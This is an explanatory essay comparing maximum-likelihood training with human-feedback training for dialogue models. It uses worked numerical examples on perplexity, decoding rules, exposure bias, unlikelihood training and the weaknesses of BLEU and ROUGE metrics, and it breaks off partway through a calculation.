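# Maximum Likelihood and Human Feedback as Training Objectives for Dialogue

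## Dialogue models, training objectives and human feedback

A dialogue model is a program that takes in a conversation and produces the next turn. The assistants and chatbots in wide use today are large language models. These are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers first train to predict text. Developers then have two main ways to train such a network for conversation. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the highest possible probability to replies that people wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's judgments of replies to build a scoring model, then train the dialogue model to produce replies that score highly. Developers of leading models typically use both methods, one after the other.

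Dialogue researchers were already arguing around 2015 that predicting what people say is the wrong target for a system that people are supposed to enjoy or rely on. The case for adding human feedback rests on this argument. Its strength depends on what one wants from the conversation and on how the system uses likelihood, which can be in more than one place.

### From a conversation to a reply

Suppose a user types "I'm climbing Ben Nevis in May." Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model takes the whole conversation so far as its context and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it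 to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. Each token therefore depends on both the user's message and the reply so far.

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the model might give "That" a probability of 0.30 as the first token and "Good" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over thousands of other tokens. After "Good", the token "luck" might get 0.80. After "Good luck", an exclamation mark might get only 0.10, because "with", "on" and a period are also likely.

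A decoding rule turns these probabilities into one reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it starts with "That" and can never produce "Good luck!". Beam search keeps several partial replies and compares their total probabilities. If no token after "That" has a probability above 0.20, the best two-token opening with "That" has a probability of at most 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. "Good luck" has 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, so beam search can find this more probable opening when greedy decoding misses it. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so about one reply in ten would begin with "Good". Real systems often combine these ideas. The basic version of Google's dialogue model LaMDA drew 16 candidate replies, sampling each token from the 40 most probable, and kept the candidate with the best score for likelihood and length, as Thoppilan, De Freitas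 and colleagues (2022) describe in *LaMDA*.

The choice of decoding rule can greatly affect how people judge a model's conversation. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of a 2.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in decoding. In one, beam search could end a reply at any length; in the other, replies had to be at least 20 tokens long. Raters compared conversations that each version held with itself and chose which speaker they would rather talk to at length. They preferred the version with longer replies 83% of the time. Since both versions used the same model, some of the dullness that critics blame on likelihood training may come from decoding.

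A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers by changing the model's parameters. If the training data contain the Ben Nevis message followed by a friend's actual answer, "Good luck!", maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of that answer and lowers the total probability of all other replies. Preference training needs a record of someone comparing replies, such as a person choosing "Good luck! Which route are you taking?" over "Good luck!"

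Finally, researchers need an evaluation metric, a score for comparing finished systems. Some metrics use the model's probabilities, others count the words that a reply shares with a human reference reply, and others are based on raters' judgments. If the reference reply to a climber is "Good luck!", a word-counting metric gives full marks to "Good luck!" and zero to "Take a waterproof, it may well snow", although the second reply is arguably more useful.

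### Log-probability and perplexity

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long replies make this product extremely small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero for a certain event and more negative the less likely the event is. For "Good luck!", leaving out the token that ends the reply, the natural logarithms are:

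| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| luck | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| ! | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| Whole reply | 0.008 | −4.828 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens in a context $x$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Here the average is 4.828 / 3 = 1.609, and its exponential is 5. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens at each step. If training raised the three probabilities to 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, perplexity would fall to 2.5.

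Researchers compute perplexity over a large set of conversations that the model did not see in training. Lower is better, and the minimum is one, which would require a probability of 1 for every token. No model of open conversation could reach this minimum, because people answer the same message in many different ways. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, reported a perplexity of 17 on film subtitles, compared with 28 for an older method based on counts of short word sequences. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, reported 10.2 for Meena, a Google chatbot, on social media conversations. The two results are not comparable, because they come from different kinds of conversation and because perplexity is an average per token, which changes with the vocabulary. Roller and colleagues warn against comparing even their own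 small and large models because of this effect of vocabulary.

Perplexity is a direct transformation of the quantity that maximum-likelihood training minimizes. This is convenient because a team can train on what it measures, but it also means that a low perplexity cannot be used to tell whether the objective was good.

### The stages of training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Given the Ben Nevis message, it might continue with the rest of a travel blog. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to answer, through further maximum-likelihood training on chosen examples of prompts with good replies. The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between replies. In RLHF, a reward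 model learns to predict the comparisons and scores new replies, while a KL penalty keeps the dialogue model close to its starting point. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop, according to *Large Language Models* (2026). Some recent recipes add a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the two pipelines that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines, both run SFT, then DPO, then this last stage. Another language model can supply the preferences in place of people, as one did for 125,000 pairs in OLMo 3's preference data. Commercial developers usually go through the sequence more than once because they keep revising the preference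 data and reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

Much of the evidence about conversation in particular comes from older systems that went through only part of this sequence. Meena's developers trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model only to predict the next token, on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Roller and colleagues pretrained their chatbot, BlenderBot, on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on smaller sets of conversations in which paid workers showed personality, empathy or knowledge. LaMDA, which had up to 137 billion parameters, used human judgments without reinforcement learning. Workers labeled replies, and LaMDA learned from the labels to filter and re-rank its own candidates. All three systems are far weaker than the assistants of 2026, but they are still useful here because each isolates one part of the training that current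 products combine.

### Humanness, engagement and groundedness

People want several things from a conversation, and three of them recur in the research. A reply can have one without the other two.

Humanness is how much a reply or a conversation resembles what a person would say. The reply "oh ok. it's about 900 metres i think" to the Ben Nevis message sounds like a person texting, but it is dull and also wrong, since the mountain is 1,345 meters high. Adiwardana and colleagues measured humanness by asking workers whether a reply looked like one a human might give in that context. Roller and colleagues showed raters two whole conversations and asked, "Which speaker sounds more human?"

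A dialogue model could reply, "I have no legs, but I have climbed it nine thousand times in simulation, and there is a lake under the summit. Shall I tell you what lives in it?" No person would write this and no source records such a lake, but the reply is engaging, and many users would say yes. Engagingness is how much raters would like to talk to the system. Roller and colleagues asked raters, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Engagement is what users actually do, such as staying longer or coming back the next day, and a rater's stated preference is at best a prediction of that behavior.

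See, Roller and colleagues (2019) concluded in *What makes a good conversation?* that a chatbot can be enjoyable without being humanlike. Their best models came close to human scores on engagingness but fell well short on humanness.

Thoppilan and colleagues measure groundedness by taking all replies that make claims about the outside world and calculating the percentage whose claims authoritative external sources can support. The reply "Ben Nevis. Height: 1,345 m. Country: Scotland." is grounded because any good atlas supports it, even though it reads like a database entry and gives the user nothing to respond to. "Good luck!" makes no claim about the outside world, so it is not counted. A system could therefore score well by saying almost nothing, which is partly why a companion measure, informativeness, is useful. It divides the number of supported replies by the number of all replies.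 Neither measure guarantees truth, because a source may be wrong, but a source does give the user something to check.

### The argument in three premises

The argument for training on human feedback runs as follows:

1. Likelihood does not track human preferences. A model can get better at predicting what people wrote without giving replies that people like better.
2. Metrics that derive from likelihood, or from overlap with human reference texts, therefore limit progress, because researchers who steer by them will miss real improvements and chase false ones.
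3. A reward learned from human judgments narrows the gap between what training optimizes and what people want.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) argued that summarization was held back by training data and a standard metric that were only rough proxies for a good summary. Dialogue researchers had met the same problem earlier. Vinyals and Le (2015) wrote that their model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function", because human communication serves longer-term aims than predicting the next step. When asked about its job in two different ways, their model answered first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor. They also called the design of a good, quick metric for conversation an open problem. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley et al., 2015) blamed the likelihood objective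 for safe, commonplace replies such as "I don't know" and proposed a replacement. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) then tested metrics borrowed from translation and summarization and found that they agreed weakly or not at all with human judgments of replies.

Criticisms of both likelihood and metrics were in print by 2016, but the remedy took longer to settle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot with reinforcement learning, but they wrote the reward by hand. It was a weighted sum of three formulas for how easy a reply is to answer, how much new information it adds and how coherent it is. A handwritten reward only works for qualities that people can specify. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) give humor as a counterexample, since nobody has a formula for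 a funny reply. People can still pick the funnier of two replies, and a reward model can learn from those choices.

The premise that likelihood is the wrong objective for dialogue has a weak and a strong form. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak form, that likelihood and preference are different things. The strong form, that lowering perplexity does not make conversation better, is an empirical claim that could be false. Vinyals and Le found an early hint against it when their model, trained to maximize likelihood, beat CleverBot, a popular rule-based chatbot, on 97 of 200 questions and lost on 60. Adiwardana and colleagues later found that versions of Meena with lower perplexity also got better ratings for making sense and being specific.

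The premise about learned rewards also needs its own evidence. Even if likelihood is a poor target and the usual metrics are unreliable, a reward model might be no better. There are also remedies that take less work to rule out first, such as a different decoding rule or better example replies for supervised fine-tuning.

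## What maximum-likelihood training rewards

Maximum-likelihood training lowers a single number, the loss, averaged over the replies in the training data. For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens in a context $x$, the loss is the negative log-probability of the reply, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

"Good luck!" had a log-probability of −4.828, so its loss is 4.828 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

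### The best possible result is a copy

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person in the data answers $x$ with $y$. Because $-\log p = -\log q + \log(q/p)$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) + \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The sum before the plus sign is the entropy of the human data, which is larger when people's replies vary more. Training cannot change it. The other sum is the KL divergence from data to model, which is zero if the model gives every reply the same probability that people do, and positive otherwise. A model therefore does best on this objective by copying the human distribution exactly, producing poor replies as often as people write them.

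Suppose a dataset contains many answers to the question of who painted *Guernica*: 60% are "Picasso", 25% are "It was Picasso" and 15% are "Dalí". The table compares a model that reproduces these proportions exactly with one that is right far more often, with each answer treated as a single unit.

| | Data | Exact copy | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Picasso" | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| "It was Picasso" | 25% | 25% | 29% |
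| "Dalí" | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| Expected loss (nats) | | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Wrong answers | | 15% | 1% |

The copy's loss of 0.94 is the entropy of the data, so no model can have a lower loss. The accurate model's loss is 0.28 higher, and this difference is its KL divergence from the data. Its loss is higher because it gives "Dalí" a probability of only 1%, so its loss on each "Dalí" in the data is 4.61 nats, compared with 1.90 for the copy. A model that never answered "Dalí" would have an infinite loss. Training the accurate model until it matched the data would improve the loss but raise the error rate from 1% to 15%.

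Maximum-likelihood training only lightly penalizes the opposite mistake, giving probability to replies that nobody writes. If the copy moved 1% of its probability to nonsense, taking it proportionally from the three answers, its loss would rise by only 0.01. But small probabilities of error add up over a long reply. With a 1% chance of a nonsensical token at each step, a 100-token reply has a 63% chance of containing at least one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens for the incoherent text that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, produced under plain sampling.

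For some purposes, a model should copy its data. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the classical case for likelihood. With enough data, the estimate converges on the true distribution, and forecasters scored by the log-probability of what happened do best by stating the probabilities they believe. A base model ought to reflect how people write, including how often they are wrong. Problems arise when developers use the same loss to teach a model how it should answer.

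### Errors of unequal weight and poor examples

Stiennon and colleagues attribute the mismatch between likelihood and quality partly to the loss not distinguishing important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking one synonym over another. The only property of an answer that affects the loss is how often people gave it. In the *Guernica* example, if the 15% answer had been "Pablo Picasso" instead of "Dalí", the two losses would still be 0.94 and 1.21, even though both models would be right every time.

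Long replies make the problem worse, since a wrong date may be one token out of fifty. A model may lower its loss more by learning which of several equivalent phrasings people favor than by getting the date right.

Stiennon and colleagues also object that the model has to spread its probability over every human example, including the bad ones. Each token of a careless reply counts as much in the loss as a token of a careful one.

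### Exposure bias

During training, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but during a conversation part of the context is its own output. If it has just produced an odd word, the context is now unlike those in its training data, which may make another odd word more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) bounds the total error a model makes when it continues its own text. The paper treats text generation as imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from records of an expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token when it continues human text. Over $T$ tokens of its own text, the total error lies between $T\epsilon$, if errors do not accumulate, and $T^2\epsilon$, if every error makes the later ones worse. For 100 tokens and an error of 0.01 per token, the total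 is between 1 and 100.

They then measured where a small GPT-2 model falls in this range. The model continued 50-token openings from Wikipedia up to a length of 512 tokens. At each step, they compared its probabilities with those of a GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the true distribution. The total error grew almost with the square of the length. It was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation under greedy decoding, 70% under beam search and 39% under plain sampling. More randomness reduced the excess to 25%, but one of these samples still falsely described General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish".

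Perplexity largely did not reflect this accumulation. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on human text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. This is expected because researchers compute perplexity with human text as the context at every step.

Other experiments suggested that exposure bias is a much smaller problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave a model either real Wikipedia text or its own text to continue. If errors compound, real text should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, the advantage was below 1% at every length from 20 to 60 tokens. The model also produced fairly good continuations of openings whose words were in random order, so it seemed able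 to recover from its mistakes.

The disagreement comes partly from the set-up. He and colleagues used plain sampling and shorter texts, while Arora and colleagues found the worst accumulation with greedy decoding and beam search. But the set-up cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Arora and colleagues also found a sizable excess under plain sampling. They measured differences in probability, some of which may never be visible in the finished text.

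Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain that if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, maximum-likelihood training comes close to it with an error that does not depend on the length of the text. If no setting does, the error can grow in proportion to length, even when a good approximation is available. They prove that any objective that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness. Methods that avoid it exist but need impractical amounts of computation.

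The popular argument that long outputs almost inevitably go wrong is weaker. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reasoned in 2023 that if each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, an output of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. At 1% per token, this gives a 37% chance for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula assumes independent errors, but a language model can look back over its own output, and error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) still detects exposure bias, using Arora and colleagues' measure, in models that learn from the outputs of larger ones.

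Exposure bias arises because a model copies the human distribution imperfectly. An exact copy would produce contexts just like the human ones and have no errors to accumulate, but it would still give the wrong answer "Dalí" 15% of the time. Better models should therefore suffer less from exposure bias, but they will still reproduce the wrong answers in the data.

### Dull and repetitive replies

Li, Galley and colleagues illustrated their complaint about safe, commonplace replies with a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Given the question "How old are you?", the model ranked "I don't know." highest, with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, ahead of "I'm fine." (−1.06) and "Twenty-five." (−1.64). Yet "I don't know" occurred in only 0.45% of the training sentences.

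A phrase this rare can still be the most likely reply because, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, dull replies are alike, while interesting ones differ from one another. Suppose 5% of people answer the question with "I don't know" and the other 95% give their ages, spread evenly from 1 to 95. Each age then has a probability of 1%, so "I don't know" is five times as likely as any single age.

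In this example the training objective has done nothing wrong. A perfect copy that sampled its replies would say "I don't know" only 5% of the time, and the dullness appears when the decoding rule searches for the most probable reply. The remedy that Li, Galley and colleagues proposed points the same way. Despite the words "objective function" in their title, they trained their models by maximum likelihood as usual and changed only how they chose among replies, using the score

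$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the reply without any message before it and $\lambda$ sets how much generic replies lose. If "I don't know" has a probability of 5% after the question about age and 2% in general, the question has made it 2.5 times likelier. An age that goes from 0.01% to 1% has become 100 times likelier, and with $\lambda = 1$ it wins. On Twitter conversations, a related version of this rule raised the number of distinct two-word sequences per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270.

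Repetition is harder to attribute to decoding alone. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time GPT-2 repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, so a decoding rule that favors probable text can get stuck in a loop. Sampling breaks most of these loops. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 90% under greedy decoding to 19% under plain sampling. The share in human text was only 3%, so the model's probabilities were also somewhat off.

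### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the likelihood objective is itself at fault. They added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. If $C_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at step $t$, the new loss for that step is

$$-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

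where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss when $\alpha$ is 1, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. In one version the unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text. In another, the model writes a continuation during training and the penalty falls on the tokens in its repeated phrases, which also gives the model practice on its own output.

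Using both versions together on Wikipedia text cut repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human writing. Perplexity worsened slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. When both models used beam search, raters found the new model's continuations more natural 82% of the time. When the old model used a good sampling rule instead, ordinary raters preferred the new model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the token-by-token version can also raise the probability of irrelevant tokens, because lowering the probability of penalized tokens shifts it to other tokens.

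Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That!*, applied the method to dialogue. On conversations between people playing assigned characters, it reduced repetition within replies by 62% and copying from the context by 53%. They also penalized words that the model used more often than people do. The table gives the percentage of words in each of four classes, defined so that human text splits into 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

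| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Likelihood training, seeking probable text | 49.1 | 28.2 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Likelihood training, plain sampling | 39.4 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 10.1 |
| Unlikelihood training, strongest penalty | 39.9 | 33.9 | 18.8 | 7.3 |

Plain sampling from the ordinary likelihood-trained model comes within one percentage point of the human share in all four word-frequency classes. Li, Roller and colleagues stress that unlikelihood training brings the share of frequent words down to the human level, but sampling is closer to human usage than the strongest unlikelihood penalty in every other class. It also avoids the rise in perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4 that came with that penalty. Likelihood training had therefore taught the model to match human usage, at least in word frequencies, and the overuse of common words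 came from decoding. However, the sampled replies shared fewer words with the human reference replies.

Their experiment on contradictions is stronger evidence against likelihood training. A speaker says, "Yes, I love watching baseball and basketball. I do not like running though." The likelihood-trained model gave "I love running" a higher probability as the next line than "I despise running". In a test with many such pairs, it gave a neutral line a higher probability than a contradictory one only 18% of the time, probably because contradictions reuse so many of the speaker's words. After unlikelihood training on lines marked as contradictions, this rose to 78%, while perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. When the context was a full conversation, the rate rose from 37% to 70%. All of these dialogue results come from automatic measures, so they do not show that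 people enjoyed the conversations more.

A program can find repeated phrases by itself, but people had to label the contradictions. Someone would also have to mark "Dalí" as unwanted in the *Guernica* example. With a penalty strength of 1, the ideal model would then give "Dalí" a probability of 7.5% instead of 15%. Getting down to 1% would take a strength of 14. Unlikelihood training is already a step toward learning from human judgments, since it needs someone to say what a reply should not be.

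### Choosing the likeliest reply

The *Guernica* example assumes that the model's replies are sampled. A model that has copied the data perfectly can still answer "Picasso" every time if the decoding rule picks the most probable reply. Holtzman and colleagues' nucleus sampling is a milder version. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share and samples from those. A share of 80% would keep the two correct answers and drop "Dalí", while 90% would keep all three.

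For tasks with a narrow range of good outputs, choosing the most likely text often works well. Stiennon and colleagues chose the most likely token at each step for their final summaries because this did better than sampling. But the method relies on the most common reply being good. If 55% of the people in the data think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that samples is wrong 55% of the time, while a model that picks the most likely reply is always wrong.

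The likeliest reply can be wrong even when most people answer correctly. Suppose that 60% of people credit Picasso with *Guernica*, split evenly between "Picasso", "It was Picasso" and "Pablo Picasso", and 40% say "Dalí". Each correct wording has a probability of only 20%, so the likeliest reply is "Dalí". "I don't know" came out ahead of 95 different ages for the same reason.

A real model's most likely output may also be an empty reply. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the most probable output of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories. For 28.71% of 1,571 prompts, it was an empty text. The empty text had an average probability of only four or five in ten thousand, but every actual story was even less likely. The training stories were clean, so this was an error of the model. When the search considered only outputs of a given length, the most likely ones were good, which fits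 with the benefit BlenderBot got from a minimum length.

Better sampling rules do not solve the problem of wrong answers either. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) proves that dropping all tokens below a suitable probability can guarantee that every remaining token has nonzero probability under the true distribution. This protects against nonsense, but it does not remove "Dalí", because people do say it.

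### Filtering the data

Developers can also remove the bad replies before training. Without "Dalí", the data become 71% "Picasso" and 29% "It was Picasso". On these data, the more accurate model from the table has a loss of 0.62, close to the minimum of 0.61, while the model that copies the old data has a loss of 0.77. Filtering therefore reverses the ranking of the two models without changing the objective, which weakens any claim that likelihood training must reproduce the average person's mistakes.

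Filtering changes what the model imitates, but to remove a wrong answer such as "Dalí", somebody has to know it is wrong. The model can also still make up falsehoods that nobody in the data wrote, and it imitates the remaining examples whatever their quality. Stiennon and colleagues reduced about 3 million Reddit posts to 123,169, keeping only forums that a general reader could understand and summaries of a suitable length. Their labelers gave the top score to only 23% of the human summaries in the filtered data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that imitated these summaries got the top score 20% of the time, close to the rate for the human summaries.

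### Replacing the logarithm

Recent work changes the loss but keeps the human examples. *Beyond Log Likelihood*, which first appeared in October 2025, compares the usual loss of $-\log p$ per token with simpler alternatives such as $-p$. Each token in the data pulls the model toward predicting it, with a strength proportional to $1-p$ under the usual loss and to $p(1-p)$ under $-p$. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.01, the strength is 0.99 under the usual loss and about 0.01 under $-p$. A model trained with $-p$ therefore learns little from tokens to which it gives very low probability. These tokens may be mistakes in the data or things that the model has yet to learn.

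Li, Qiu and colleagues found that whether the usual loss, $-\log p$, or $-p$ works better depends on how capable the base model already is at the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, on worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 22.7% with the usual loss and 36.5% with $-p$. Using the usual loss but skipping all tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2%. In medicine, the two losses gave similar results. The usual loss did better on puzzles about text drawn in decorative lettering, which the base models could hardly solve before fine-tuning. A general 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.2% of these puzzles after training with the usual loss and none after training with $-p$.

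Their results on general instructions are closer to dialogue. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 140,000 examples and compared the answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. After an adjustment for length, the models trained with $-p$ won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. The trend favors $-p$ for larger models, but the differences are modest and no people judged the replies.

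Other proposals from 2025 give examples different weights or add terms that control how spread out the model's probabilities are. Li, Qiu and colleagues regard many of them as further ways of relying on what is already likely under the model.

On the *Guernica* answers, $-p$ does fix the ranking. The loss is now minus the average probability that a model gives to the answers in the data, which is −0.445 for the exact copy and −0.494 for the more accurate model. However, a model that always answers "Picasso" gets the best score, −0.60. In effect, this loss trains a model to choose the likeliest reply, so it has the same weakness as choosing that reply after training. If 55% of people in the data name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the ideal model under $-p$ would say "Sydney" every time.

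## How automatic metrics hold back a dialogue system

A team that builds a dialogue model uses automatic scores to train the model, to choose between versions of it, and to show other researchers how good the finished system is. A flawed score causes different problems in each of these uses. Researchers have used likelihood for all three, as the loss during training and as perplexity afterwards.

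### Training, choosing and reporting

In training, the flaw ends up in the model, as the wrong answer "Dalí" did in the *Guernica* example.

When a team chooses between finished versions, the worst a flawed score can do is lead it to pick a poor one. If the quality of ten versions follows a bell curve, the best will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical version. If the score also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of $r$ with quality, the version with the highest score will on average be only $1.54r$ standard deviations better. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 0.62 standard deviations, and with a correlation of zero, using the score is no better than picking at random. The score can also rank a worse version above a better one. A team that chose by perplexity would reject the more accurate *Guernica* model in favor of the exact copy.

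When a team publishes its scores on an automatic metric, other teams adopt the methods that raised the scores and drop the methods that did not, so the field can lose a good idea because it scored poorly.

People could do the judging at all three points, but they are slow and expensive. *Predictive Engagement* (Ghazarian et al., 2020) notes that human evaluation is not feasible for choosing a model's settings, which can mean comparing a great many versions. Teams therefore tend to save human raters for the finished system and use automatic scores before that. If an automatic score eliminates the best version, the raters never see it, so the mistake is hard to notice.

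### Word-overlap scores

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It measures how many of a candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference text:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. The first factor lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference.

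ROUGE, a set of metrics from summarization, compares a candidate text with a reference text. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that the candidate contains, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for two-word sequences. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

Suppose a user again writes "I'm climbing Ben Nevis in May", and the reference reply is "Take warm clothes, there may be snow at the top." The table shows how two other replies score against the reference when punctuation and capital letters are ignored.

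| Reply | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice! Which route are you doing?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Take warm clothes, there may be sharks at the top." | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The question about the route is as good a reply as the reference, but it scores zero because the two have no words in common. If the friend in the data had asked about the route instead, the advice about warm clothes would have scored zero. The reply about sharks scores well because nine of its ten words match the reference.

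Word overlap makes more sense in translation, where the source sentence determines most of what a good translation can contain. Having several references for each sentence also helps, since BLEU counts a match with any of them. In open conversation there may be thousands of good replies, and four or five references would still miss nearly all of them. Averaging over many conversations does not help either, because the reply with the highest expected overlap uses words that many possible references contain. The average therefore favors the same commonplace replies that Li, Galley and colleagues complained about.

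In 2016, Liu, Lowe and colleagues found that automatic metrics agreed only weakly with human judgments on Twitter conversations, and not at all on technical conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Ghazarian and colleagues attribute this result to the huge variety of valid replies. It was one reason dialogue researchers began to train models as evaluators.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

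A weak correlation shows that a metric is poor, but not that a better one would lead to better systems. Stiennon and colleagues tested both claims on summarization. They started with supervised models trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Paid labelers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, written by people or by various models. The team collected 64,832 of these comparisons and used them to train new summarizers with RLHF.

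The main test was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one by the post's author. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model even more often, and gave 45% of its summaries the top score for overall quality, more than twice the share for the supervised model of the same size. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%), so the labelers seem to have applied the researchers' standard.

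Length explains some of the improvement, because the feedback models learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred the feedback models' summaries to the human ones by about five percentage points, but they still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised one.

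It is harder to say how much of the rest came from the change of objective, because the supervised models learned only from Reddit users' summaries, while the feedback models also learned from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. A fairer test would have included a supervised model trained on good summaries that the same labelers were paid to write. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this baseline and say the project was already too expensive. Their result shows that human comparisons can greatly improve a model that imitates ordinary writers, but not that comparisons are worth more than examples that cost the same.

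### Agreement with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often automatic scores favored the summary that a labeler preferred, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. ROUGE agreed with the labeler about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time on pairs from the feedback model. The agreement rate for a summary's log-probability under a supervised model also fell to 50% or less on the feedback model's summaries, and computing the log-probability with a larger model did not reliably help. The reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time.

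The drop from 57% to 50% matters more than it may seem to. Suppose labelers prefer system B's summary to system A's in 60% of pairs, and ROUGE matches the labeler's choice 57% of the time whichever system the labeler chose. ROUGE then favors system B in

$$0.60 \times 0.57 + 0.40 \times 0.43 = 51.4\%$$

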